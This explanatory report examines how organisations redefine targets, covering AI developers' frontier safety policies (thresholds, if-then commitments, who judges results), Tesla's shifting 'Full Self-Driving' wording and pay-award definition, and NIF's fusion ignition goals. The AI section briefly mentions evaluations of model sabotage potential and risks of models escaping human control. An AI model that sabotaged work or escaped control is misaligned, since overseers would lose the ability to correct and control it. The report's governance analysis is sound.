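# Redefined milestones and accountability for AI safety commitments

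## What counts as redefining a target, and how AI safety policies set theirs

A milestone is a stated target with a measure, a level to reach, conditions under which it counts and usually a date. Companies, laboratories and governments announce milestones so that investors, customers or taxpayers can later check whether the work went as promised. An organisation that misses a milestone can report the miss, or it can change what the milestone means and then report a success or report nothing. Redefining a target or duty means changing its measure, level, scope or conditions after announcing it.

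Organizations redefine targets in car making, fusion research, weapons buying and medicine. The practice now matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because, since 2023, leading developers have written rules for themselves about which abilities would make a model dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. The companies wrote the first of these rules voluntarily and can rewrite them.

### The parts of a milestone

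A hypothetical bus company announces in January that by 31 December, 95% of its arrivals will be within five minutes of the timetable, on all twenty routes and in all weather. The company will refund a tenth of the price of every annual pass if it falls short, and the city transport office will measure the result. In December the office finds that 88% of arrivals are within five minutes of the timetable.

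A change to any part of that announcement can rescue the company:

| Part | January wording | Later wording | What happens to the 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Arrivals at every stop | Departures from the first stop | 97% of buses set off on time, so the company reports a success |
| Level | 95% | 85% | 88% is now enough |
| Scope | All twenty routes | Routes outside the city centre | The slowest buses drop out and the figure rises to 96% |
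| Conditions | In all weather | On days without snow or roadworks | The figure rises to 95% |
| Date | 31 December | 31 December of the next year | Nothing is due yet |
| Consequence | A refund | A review of the refund scheme | The miss stands, but passengers get no money |
| Adjudicator | The city transport office | The company's operations manager | The manager counts unclear records as on time and finds 95% |

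The adjudicator is whoever has the authority to decide whether the company met the target. Changing the date, consequence or adjudicator does not change what "on time" means, so it is not a redefinition in the strict sense, but it can let the company avoid the same refund.

Duties that depend on a trigger are easier to escape. Suppose the company also promises to take its buses off the road if more than 2% fail a brake inspection. When 3% fail, it decides that worn brakes no longer count as a failure if they still stop the bus. The failure rate drops to 1%, so the buses stay on the road. A passenger who reads only the new rule has no reason to suspect a broken promise. AI safety policies consist largely of duties that depend on a trigger.

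### Admissions, revisions and quiet redefinitions

An organisation that misses a target can simply admit it. In an October 2024 entry in its online log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reported that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because, it said, rushing makes the tests worse. The company did double a deadline it had just missed, but it published the miss, the new interval and the reason together, so anyone who finds the reason weak can challenge it.

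An organisation can make an open revision without having missed a target. It states the old rule, the new rule and why it prefers the new one. For instance, when Anthropic (2026) replaced its whole safety policy in February, it published a post about the thinking behind the changes.

A redefinition is quiet if the organisation doesn't say plainly that it missed the original target or dropped the original duty, even if nobody meant to deceive. The bus company's redefinition is quiet if its year-end leaflet advertises "97% on time" without mentioning that the figure now describes departures. The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's log describes a borderline case. The company had replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first. Anthropic believed the new tests were stronger, and perhaps they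 were, but until it amended the policy, it was using different tasks from the ones it had published. Anthropic later disclosed this itself, which many organisations don't do.

Sometimes a policy's wording stays the same, and the dispute is over whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold. Anthropic did not redefine the threshold, but a company can interpret a vague threshold a little more leniently with each new model, and a log of changes to the policy would not show it.

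Intent is hard to prove in any of these situations. Outsiders rarely see the internal discussion, and people who change a rule often have both a good reason and a convenient one. An organisation also knows more about a target when it falls due than when it was set, so an informed correction and a self-serving one may have the same timing and wording. The definition of quiet redefinition therefore depends on what the organisation told people, which outsiders can check.

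Some revisions are good, and a young field should have many of them. The first thresholds for dangerous AI were partly guesses, and some developers said so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that left certain thresholds and safeguards to "a future iteration of this policy". A revision can also tighten the rules, as Google's did in April 2026 when it added warning levels for less severe harms. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, say they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow in practice. They also worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

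Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes close to a rule against redefining targets. The company says it will "strive to avoid" making its safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This rightly distinguishes lowering a goal because it cannot be met from changing it for other reasons. However, "strive" is only a promise to try, and the company describes these goals as public goals, not hard commitments.

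### Five questions for each case

Outsiders can usually establish five facts without reading anyone's mind:

1. **What was the original wording?** A paraphrase, even an honest one, tends to lose the condition on which the dispute turns.
2. **What replaced it?** Marked-up copies help. Anthropic publishes them for several versions of its policy. Google's version history describes the changes in the latest version and gives only dates for the three before it.
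3. **When did the change come, relative to the result?** Nobody can tailor a rule to a result that nobody knows. A change after a bad result, or during the test, needs a better explanation. Publication dates can mislead here, since a developer may know its internal results well before the public does.
4. **What notice did the organisation give?** A press release that names the abandoned target is one thing, and a new footnote is another.
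5. **Who decided?** It matters whether the person who approved the change would also have borne the cost of the miss.

It is a bad sign when people who stand to lose under a rule change it late and with little notice. This doesn't prove the change was unjustified, because a rule that is inconvenient for them may also be wrong.

### How a frontier safety policy works

In a frontier safety policy, an AI developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more made the same promise later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

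Three of these policies matter most here. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, at version 3.4 since July 2026, combines recommendations for the whole industry with the company's own goals and regular public reports on risk. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to track biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. The company was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies to Google DeepMind's models and covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and the risks from models that speed up AI research or escape human control.

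Most policies centre on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an if-then commitment. The developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model has a given capability, and to delay if they are not ready. The pause commitment is the promise to stop training or release until the safeguards exist.

Under Google's framework, staff first identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm. For each one, they set a capability threshold, defined as the minimum ability a model would need to cause that harm. The policy calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches the threshold. A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if, in Google's reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

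Google then runs early warning evaluations. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power so that they do not mistake a badly equipped model for a weak one. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below the real one, to flag models that might reach the real one before the next round of tests. A model that reaches the real threshold needs to meet a safeguard standard, which is a required level of security or misuse protection. For the weapons threshold, Google recommends security that can withstand insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, because a thief who takes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can strip out its protections. Before a public release, staff also assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

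Each step has the same parts as the bus company's promise, and each leaves Google some latitude. The misuse protections apply only to releases outside Google, not to internal use or further development. Google may accept a lower level of security if comparable public models have weaker protection. This is a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards when rivals do not follow similar rules. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges it still far from the real threshold, Google may move the alert threshold. The framework gives no figures for these alerts, so an outsider would struggle to notice the change.

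Meta's policy takes the same step further. If a model appears to make one of the policy's catastrophic scenarios possible, Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it finds some, it adds new scenarios to its framework and assesses the model again. Meta would then be redefining its target after seeing the result, though it has announced the procedure in advance. This may well be sensible, since a model that completes the steps in a test might still not make a real attack feasible. But a company that just wanted a lower rating could use the same procedure.

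METR's list of common elements shows how far the twelve policies share this structure:

| Element | What it covers | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Protection against misuse | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the developer will not release | 9 |
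| Conditions for halting development | When the developer will stop building | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Tests that draw out all a model can do | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When the developer tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Policy updates | How the developer changes the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies provided for changing their policies, and eight provided for halting development. The count of eight overstates some companies' commitments. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, wrote that it must pause development of a model if it cannot reach the required security level. NVIDIA is also among the eight, but its policy only refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

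The thresholds also differ in how precisely anyone can check them. xAI will release a model only if the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These limits leave little room for dispute, though the one for honesty is not demanding. Microsoft described its thresholds in words because descriptions are more flexible. Many of these descriptions rely on the phrase "acceptable level" of risk, and METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its list that there was no consensus on what counts as acceptable.

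### Who judges the result

In most cases the company writes the threshold, runs the test and decides what the result means. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also settles questions of interpretation. The board must approve changes to the policy, and it consults an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming its members.

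There are practical reasons for developers to assess their own models. They have access to the unreleased models and much of the expertise, and they sometimes reach conclusions that go against their own interests. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI placed its own model at the highest level of cyber risk and accepted stronger safeguards as a result.

Outsiders have also gained some access. Anthropic commissions a roughly annual review of whether it followed its own procedures, though not of whether its judgements were right. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it had brought in assessors from four organisations, including METR, to work inside the company. Anthropic goes further in its own policy, writing that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and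 whether those arguments are good enough.

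## Tesla and the meaning of "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla has sold an option called "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) since 2016. Ten years later, the version that car owners can buy still needs a driver to watch the road. The company has changed how it describes the option and what its cars' hardware can do, as well as the definition of FSD it uses to determine the pay of its chief executive, Elon Musk. Like the AI developers, Tesla set its own targets, but it also charged customers up to $15,000 each for a product that had yet to meet them.

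### The levels of driving automation

Engineers usually describe driving automation with six levels defined by SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road at all times and corrects mistakes |
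| 3 | Drives itself under set conditions | Takes over when the car gives an alert |
| 4 | Drives itself under set conditions and stops safely if something goes wrong | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

For Tesla, the most important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 4. At Level 2, the person behind the wheel still counts as the driver if there is a crash, however rarely they touch the wheel. At Level 4, they can sleep during the trip, or the car can travel without them. The levels describe who has to watch the road, not how well the car drives. A taxi that works only in one city in dry weather can be Level 4, while a car that can handle almost any road is Level 2 if a person must supervise it.

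Tesla's FSD was a Level 2 system in 2025, according to New Atlas' *Has Tesla given up on autonomous driving?* (2025). Mercedes-Benz had approval for a Level 3 system that worked in traffic jams at up to about 40 miles per hour. Level 4 was available only in robotaxis, such as Waymo's, and not in cars sold to private owners. Tesla had promised a car that needed no driver, but neither it nor Mercedes-Benz sold one.

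### How the wording changed

On 19 October 2016 Musk told reporters that every car leaving the factory had the hardware for Level 5, "literally meaning hardware capable of full self-driving for driver-less capability". Judge Rita Lin recorded his words in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), part of a lawsuit by Tesla owners. Tesla made a similar claim on its website and then moved away from it in stages:

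| Date | Place | Tesla's wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Web page on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system | Cars "have the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" | (original claim) |
| Early 2019 | The same page | Hardware that can run Autopilot now and offer "full self-driving capabilities in the future" | Self-driving moves into the future |
| 2024 | Order page | "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | Replaces "Full Self-Driving Capability" |
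| September 2025 | Musk's pay agreement | "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions" | A system can count as FSD without being autonomous |
| October 2025 | Letter to shareholders | Every car is "designed for autonomy" | No claim about the hardware |
| October 2026 | European websites | "Tesla Assisted Driving" | No mention of self-driving |

The 2016 hardware claim had no date, and nobody could fully test it until Tesla wrote the software. Musk attached a much clearer milestone to it when he said a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" by the end of 2017. In May 2017 he wrote that the drive was still on for the end of the year. In 2019 he wrote that Tesla could have "gamed" such a journey in 2018 but would do it in 2019, when every owner with FSD could do the same. By August 2025 Tesla did not dispute that it had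 yet to provide this ability. Musk moved the date in public replies to people who asked, so this is a plain case of a slipping deadline.

The 2019 rewrite of the website is harder to judge. The Drive's *Tesla Transforms “Full Self-Driving” and “Tesla Network” Language* compares the two versions. Its source was a member of an owners' forum who had posted marked-up images of the old and new text. Tesla removed its claims that the cars would be much safer than a human driver. It also deleted, without replacing it, a sentence about the Tesla Network, a planned service on which owners could hire out their self-driving cars. But some of the new text was stricter, saying that unsupervised use would depend on "reliability far in excess of human drivers", shown over billions of miles. Tesla also stated more prominently that the current features did not make the car autonomous. The 2019 text therefore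 gave buyers a better description of the product than the 2016 text had.

Judge Lin found that the hardware claim stayed on the Autopilot page until August 2024. This fits with the 2019 rewrite only if she regarded the later wording as a version of the same claim. That seems reasonable, since Tesla was still telling buyers that the hardware was good enough.

In 2024 Tesla began adding "(Supervised)" to the product's name, first in software releases, where it replaced "beta", and later on the order page, which had still offered "Full Self-Driving Capability". Electrek's *Tesla self-driving promises are getting weaker on new cars* points out that new customers then appeared to be buying only the supervised product, with no unsupervised version to follow. The only remaining hint of one was the word "currently", in a note that the "currently enabled features" needed supervision. By then Tesla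 had cut the price from $15,000 to $8,000, although Musk had said it would rise as the software improved.

Meanwhile, Tesla had found that the computers in its 2016 cars were too weak and replaced them free of charge for customers who had bought FSD. The replacement, Hardware 3, was also too weak. On Tesla's earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2024, Musk said the company would have to upgrade it for people who had bought FSD, and that the work would be "painful and difficult". This was the closest Tesla came to saying outright that its 2016 claim had been wrong. When Electrek's *Tesla changes ‘all cars have self-driving hardware’ wording as HW3 lawsuits loom* appeared in October 2025, the company had still not offered these owners a solution.

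The article was about a sentence in Tesla's letter to shareholders for the third quarter of 2025: "Every Tesla vehicle delivered today is designed for autonomy". A car can be designed for autonomy and still lack the necessary hardware, so this claim is harder to disprove than Tesla's earlier claim about hardware. Electrek speculated that Tesla wanted to be able to deny free upgrades to later buyers. Tesla did limit its legal exposure when it took down the hardware claim in August 2024, because Judge Lin therefore excluded anyone who bought FSD after July 2024 from the owners' lawsuit.

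Most of these changes meet the definition of a quiet redefinition. Tesla published each new wording, but readers had to compare it with the old one to see what Tesla had removed. Adding "(Supervised)" is the most defensible change because it tells new buyers the important fact that they must supervise the car, though it doesn't help people who paid in 2017 for a car that would drive itself.

### The definition of FSD in Musk's pay award

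In September 2025 Tesla's board granted Musk up to 423.7 million shares, which he can earn over ten years. Shareholders approved the award that November with about 77% of the vote. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), includes the signed agreement, which divides the shares into twelve equal parts, or tranches.

To earn the first tranche, Musk must bring Tesla's market value to $2 trillion and meet any one of twelve operational milestones. Each further tranche needs a higher market value and one more milestone, up to $8.5 trillion and all twelve. Eight of the milestones are profit targets. Two more are to deliver 20 million cars and a million robots. The remaining two concern self-driving:

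| Milestone | What counts | Can a supervised product meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million active FSD subscriptions | Paid subscriptions or one-off purchases that give access to FSD, as a daily average over three months | Yes |
| 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation | Vehicles that use FSD to offer transport "without a human driver in the vehicle", as a daily average over three months | Not with a driver at the wheel |

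The answer for subscriptions depends on the agreement's definition of FSD, which is "an advanced driving system, regardless of the marketing name used", that can perform transport tasks with "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions". A system that needs constant supervision would fail the definition if it required autonomous functionality, but "or similar" arguably covers a car that steers, changes lanes and stops at lights while its driver watches. The restriction to specified driving conditions is unremarkable, since it applies to Level 4 systems too.

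Suppose 10 million people pay for today's supervised product for three months, and all of them keep their eyes on the road as instructed. Tesla would meet the milestone even though no car had driven a mile without supervision. Free trials don't count, but one-time purchases and monthly subscriptions do, at any price, and one person with two subscriptions counts twice. If Tesla's value also averaged $2 trillion over both the past six months and the past thirty days, Musk would earn the first tranche of 35.3 million shares. He would have to stay at the company until March 2033 to keep them, and he would benefit only from the rise in the share price above $334.09. Each $100 of that rise would be worth about $3.5 billion to him.

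Tesla already counts this way. Its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) explains in a footnote that the company's subscription figure follows the pay award and includes both one-off and monthly payments. The total that quarter was 1.28 million, according to *Elon's 2025 Tesla CEO Award*, a blog post by Basenor, which sells car accessories. Those customers had the supervised product.

The robotaxi milestone is much firmer, because "without a human driver in the vehicle" rules out the ordinary supervised product. The wording still leaves some room for argument, since an employee monitoring the car from the passenger seat may not be a "driver", and someone steering it remotely is not "in the vehicle". However, Tesla's 2026 update refers to "unsupervised Robotaxis" when explaining which ones count as delivered cars, which suggests the stricter reading.

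Only this milestone requires a driverless car, so Musk could in principle earn eleven of the twelve tranches without one. But it is hard to see how Tesla would reach a value of $7.5 trillion and annual profits, as the agreement defines them, of $400 billion by selling driver assistance.

The agreement also allows a tranche to pay out from September 2028 without the required number of milestones if events outside Tesla's control have badly hurt its chances of meeting the goals for subscriptions, robots or robotaxis. These events include laws that restrict self-driving, and even government "inaction". Tesla's market value must still be high enough, and must have held up for a year. The board, acting through directors without a personal interest in the award, has "final authority to interpret, count and calculate" whether Musk has met a milestone, and must use it in good faith.

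Critics saw the definition as a retreat. Electrek's *Tesla changes meaning of ‘Full Self-Driving’, gives up on promise of autonomy* argues that Tesla could cut the price of FSD, push customers towards it and trigger a huge payment to Musk. Landymore's *Tesla Admits That Its Cars May Never Fully Drive Themselves* suggests that the board may have wanted to make the milestones easier. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, however, said in an interview that Tesla filed with the SEC that Musk would receive nothing unless he met "pretty ambitious goals".

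Denholm is right that the award as a whole is demanding, and the market value targets would stop Musk from being paid for cheap subscriptions alone. Tesla also has an innocent reason to define FSD "regardless of the marketing name", because it uses different names in different countries. The definition did not alter any earlier pay target or any customer's contract, and shareholders could read it before they voted. But none of this explains why the definition includes "or similar". Tesla uses "FSD" both for a product that drives itself and for one that doesn't. It could have avoided this by naming an SAE level, or by reusing the phrase about a human driver from its definition of a robotaxi a few lines further down.

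### Tesla's warnings and its robotaxis

On its support page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla tells drivers several times to pay attention. It writes that the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous" and that drivers must not "become complacent". On the same page, it tells drivers to begin by tapping a button labelled "Start Self-Driving".

In court, Tesla has argued that its manuals and contracts made the need for a driver "crystal clear", and that its website said self-driving would depend on software validation and regulatory approval. Judge Lin was not persuaded. She wrote that the manuals described what the car could do now, while the hardware claim was about what it would be able to do later. A buyer could also believe that the hardware was ready and only regulatory approval was missing. The owners produced evidence that Tesla had never applied for approval to deploy a Level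 3 or higher vehicle in California.

Tesla's better defence is that it kept working on autonomy, contrary to what some concluded in 2025. In June of that year it began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, with ten to twelve cars and human supervision. Progress was slow at first, but *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the Austin fleet seemed to be running without supervisors. In early November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla carried passengers with no safety monitor in the car, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. All seven cities are in Texas and Florida.

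The fleet is still far short of the million vehicles Musk needs for the pay milestone. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports just over 1,300 vehicles at the start of December 2026, a number Kothari took from a website that relies partly on crowdsourced data. Some are Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals, which were running in Austin and Dallas and were due to start in Miami on 10 December.

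Tesla's way of counting miles has become less clear. In September 2026 the company announced a million "unsupervised" miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December it announced ten million "autonomous" miles. Tesla gave no details, and Kothari could not tell whether the new total included supervised rides or testing. If both totals count only unsupervised miles, the fleet must have gone from roughly 16,000 miles a day in August to an average of 100,000 a day in the autumn. That is possible, since 1,300 cars could do it by driving less than 80 miles a day each. But the fleet was still growing during those months, and the change from "unsupervised" to "autonomous" would also explain much of the jump. Tesla could settle this by publishing the unsupervised total again.

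None of this fulfils the 2016 promise, which was about cars that customers owned. Tesla runs the robotaxis itself, in chosen areas, as a Level 4 service does. Tesla has also said that customers may receive their own Cybercabs by the end of 2026. Dow (2026) objects in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that customers could not use these cars at all. The cars would still count towards the 20 million deliveries under the pay agreement, because a car is delivered once control of it passes to the buyer.

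Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced in January 2021 that it would stop calling its technology "self-driving" and say "fully autonomous" instead, because some carmakers used the older term for systems that needed a driver. It also reports safety results for "rider-only" miles, meaning those with nobody at the wheel. Outsiders can check this measure easily because it depends only on whether the car has a driver. Waymo's first 10 million autonomous miles, however, took ten years, and a trained driver sat behind the wheel for most of them. By August 2026 its total had passed 200 million, according to Kothari. Waymo also had an easier promise to keep than Tesla, because it offered rides in particular places and never told private owners that their cars would one day drive themselves across the country.

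### Regulators and courts

Tesla changed its product names most clearly when a regulator could keep the company out of a market. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers to sell in the state, accused Tesla of false advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". During the case, Tesla added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive and threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars unless the company corrected the marketing. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the DMV dropped the suspension in February 2026.

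Tesla also moved away from the FSD name in Europe in October 2026 to help win approval for the system, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Its European websites, including the German one, now call the same software "Tesla Assisted Driving", as The Munich Eye's *Tesla renames driving software in Europe amid criticism* reports. Tesla had already switched to "Intelligent Assisted Driving" in China in 2025. Its US website still used "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in October 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *特斯拉弃用“自动驾驶”命名，以争取欧洲监管批准*. Tesla evidently had an accurate name available and used it where it had to.

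A new name helps future buyers, but people who had already paid went to court and have won little so far. Investors also sued, claiming that Tesla and Musk had deceived them about the technology. *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech* (Perera, 2025) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in December 2025, partly because they had not identified any false statement they could sue over. Owners in China have also brought a case. In Australia, buyers of the Model 3 and Model Y accuse Tesla of misleading them about self-driving, sudden braking and battery range. *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (Levine, 2025) reports that the two sides were still exchanging documents in August 2026 and had not settled.

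The California owners' case has dealt with the wording in more detail than any of the others. Thomas LoSavio, the lead plaintiff, paid $8,000 in early 2017 for FSD and a lesser package called Enhanced Autopilot. He had seen the hardware claim on Tesla's website and in a newsletter, and had read that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. He and other owners sued in September 2022 under laws on fraud, false advertising and unfair competition. Some of these laws can also apply to AI developers' published promises.

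To sue as a group, the owners had to show that practically all of them had encountered the same statement. Tesla countered that in December 2019 more than 11 million people visited its site, but only about 14,000 opened the Autopilot page. In August 2025 Judge Lin sided with the owners on the hardware claim. She reasoned that because Tesla doesn't advertise on television or sell through independent dealers, people about to spend thousands of dollars on FSD would very probably read the page that described it. She did not extend this reasoning to the cross-country drive. Musk had mentioned it only four times, and one of his posts had drawn about 300 reactions. The owners therefore could not use that promise as a group, although it was the one with a clear test and a date.

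On 16 October 2026 the appeals court threw out Judge Lin's order, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports. The three judges held that there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. They did not decide whether the hardware claim was false, and the case continues. For now, thousands of Californian buyers cannot pursue their claims together. They can still sue individually, but she had already noted that the sums at stake are too small, and lawsuits too expensive, for that to be worth much.

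## The National Ignition Facility and the meaning of fusion ignition

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Outside reviewers defined its main goal in 1997, before it was built, whereas Tesla wrote its own definitions and could rewrite them. NIF's goal was ignition, the point at which a fusion reaction heats its own fuel enough to keep spreading. The US government wanted ignition mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding any, though it also hoped to learn about fusion as a source of electricity. NIF missed its 2012 deadline and met the 1997 definition in 2022. In between, its scientists announced successes by other measures, some of which sounded much like the original goal.

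### Three ways to break even

NIF fires 192 beams of ultraviolet light into a hohlraum, a metal can about a centimetre tall. The walls turn the light into X-rays, which heat a two-millimetre-wide capsule at the centre. The capsule's surface blows off, and the recoil drives the rest inwards at about 400 kilometres per second. This squeezes and heats the fuel inside, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei fuse into helium and release energy for about a tenth of a billionth of a second, until the fuel blows apart.

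Most of the energy never reaches the fuel. A shot takes about 300 megajoules (MJ) of electricity, or 83 kilowatt-hours, and the laser delivers about 2 MJ of light to the target. Only about 20 kilojoules (kJ), or 0.02 MJ, ends up in the fuel. Researchers therefore use several definitions of energy gain, which *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021) reviews. "Breakeven" can mean that any of these ratios has reached 1:

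| Ratio | Fusion energy divided by | Fusion energy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | Energy delivered to the fuel | About 0.02 MJ |
| Target gain | Laser energy reaching the target | About 2 MJ |
| Facility gain | Electricity drawn from the grid | About 300 MJ |

Matching the electricity used takes about 15,000 times as much fusion energy as matching the energy delivered to the fuel. Someone who hears only that a laboratory "got more energy out than it put in" can't tell which it achieved.

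### The definition from 1997

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997) acknowledged that researchers did not agree on what ignition meant, so the committee adopted a working definition, "gain greater than unity", where gain is the fusion energy divided by the laser energy. The National Academies' *Executive Summary* of the review specifies that the laser energy means the energy hitting the whole target, including the hohlraum, so NIF's designers could not improve the ratio by leaving out the energy that the hohlraum wastes.

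The committee had a reason not to worry much about the exact level. In Livermore's calculations, the fusion energy rose from almost nothing to its full value over a small range of laser energy. At the planned laser energy, the predicted gain was about 6. If the predictions were right, NIF would either fall far short of the level or exceed it by a wide margin.

The review also named two intermediate markers. At a gain of about 0.1, alpha particles (the helium nuclei that fusion produces) would double the temperature at the centre of the fuel. At about 0.3, the burn would start to spread into the colder fuel around it. Anyone who later announced one of these steps could cite a 1997 document that treated it as progress towards ignition.

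The committee was less strict about NIF's readiness for construction. An earlier agreement had listed experiments to complete before construction, including one on how instabilities mix the capsule material into the fuel. Researchers had not completed that experiment, and had compressed a suitable target to only a tenth of its original radius, though they had projected a twentieth. The committee called the milestone unrealistic with existing lasers and judged that completing it was not worth a delay. It stated this openly rather than quietly redefining the milestone. Going ahead may still have been a mistake, since mixing turned out to be one of the main problems in NIF's first ignition experiments. However, a test on a smaller laser might not have revealed how bad the mixing would be.

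### The missed deadline

The target date for ignition changed more often than the definition. FPAC (1990), a federal advisory committee's report, recommended upgrading an older laser to reach ignition before 2000. The date was 2010 when JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, reviewed NIF's prospects, and between fiscal years 2010 and 2012 in GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, a report by Congress's auditors.

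NIF opened in 2009, five years late, and its scientists began a formal push called the National Ignition Campaign. *Inertial Fusion in NNSA* (Quintenz, 2012) lists the campaign's seven key milestones and their due dates. Quintenz ran the fusion programme at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that pays for NIF. The last milestone, to "Produce Gain of 1" by the end of September 2012, turned the committee's working definition of ignition into a target with a date.

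The campaign completed five of the seven milestones but failed to demonstrate significant alpha heating or ignition. The shortfall was too large to plausibly present as a near miss. The best shots of 2011 and 2012 released 2.5 kJ of fusion energy, several hundred times too little for a gain of 1.

Congressional committees had also required a report by 30 November 2012 on the barriers to ignition, a plan for reassessing the programme and the NNSA's best judgement on whether NIF could ever succeed. According to *Report defines new path for NIF* (2012), the NNSA told Congress that it was too early to say whether NIF could reach ignition. The laser exceeded its original specification, but the fuel reached only half the expected pressure, and the computer models were wrong because of "an inadequate understanding of key physics issues". The agency cut ignition experiments to 40% of the following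 year's shots and promised another assessment at the end of fiscal year 2015.

That assessment led to the clearest change of target in NIF's history. The NNSA wrote that the question was now "if" NIF would reach ignition in its current form, not when, according to Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016). Its new goal was to "determine the efficacy of reaching ignition on NIF" by 2020. NIF could meet this goal by showing that ignition was impossible. Stephen Dean, president of the nonprofit Fusion Power Associates, said of the officials, "They don't want to be held to ignition."

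Dean was right that the new goal was much easier to meet, but the NNSA did not hide the old one. In its review, the agency described the campaign as a failure and blamed both the models and "a failed approach to scientific program management". Under the definitions used here, the change of goal was an open revision after a miss.

Dean also thought the department had shifted its justification for NIF from energy to weapons research, a complaint similar to one other critics had made in 2012. The evidence for this claim is weaker, because the 1997 review had already put weapons work "foremost" among NIF's purposes and said the laser would be useful for it even without ignition. The 2012 plan did shift experiments towards weapons, but the weapons mission predated the missed goal.

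### Fuel gain in 2014

In February 2014 Omar Hurricane and colleagues at Livermore announced that NIF had achieved a fuel gain above 1. Their best shot released about 17 kJ of fusion energy from fuel that had received about 9 kJ, a gain of about 1.9. The laser had delivered 1.9 MJ, so the target gain was 0.009. Ignition by the 1997 definition required a target gain more than a hundred times higher, and NIF was also well below the lower of the committee's two markers.

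Fuel gain was still a sensible thing to measure. The campaign had struggled because the fuel did not heat itself enough, and these experiments showed alpha particles adding substantially to the heat. This was roughly the other milestone that NIF had missed in 2012. Researchers learn little about whether an implosion is improving from a ratio dominated by losses in the hohlraum, which happen before the fuel gets any energy.

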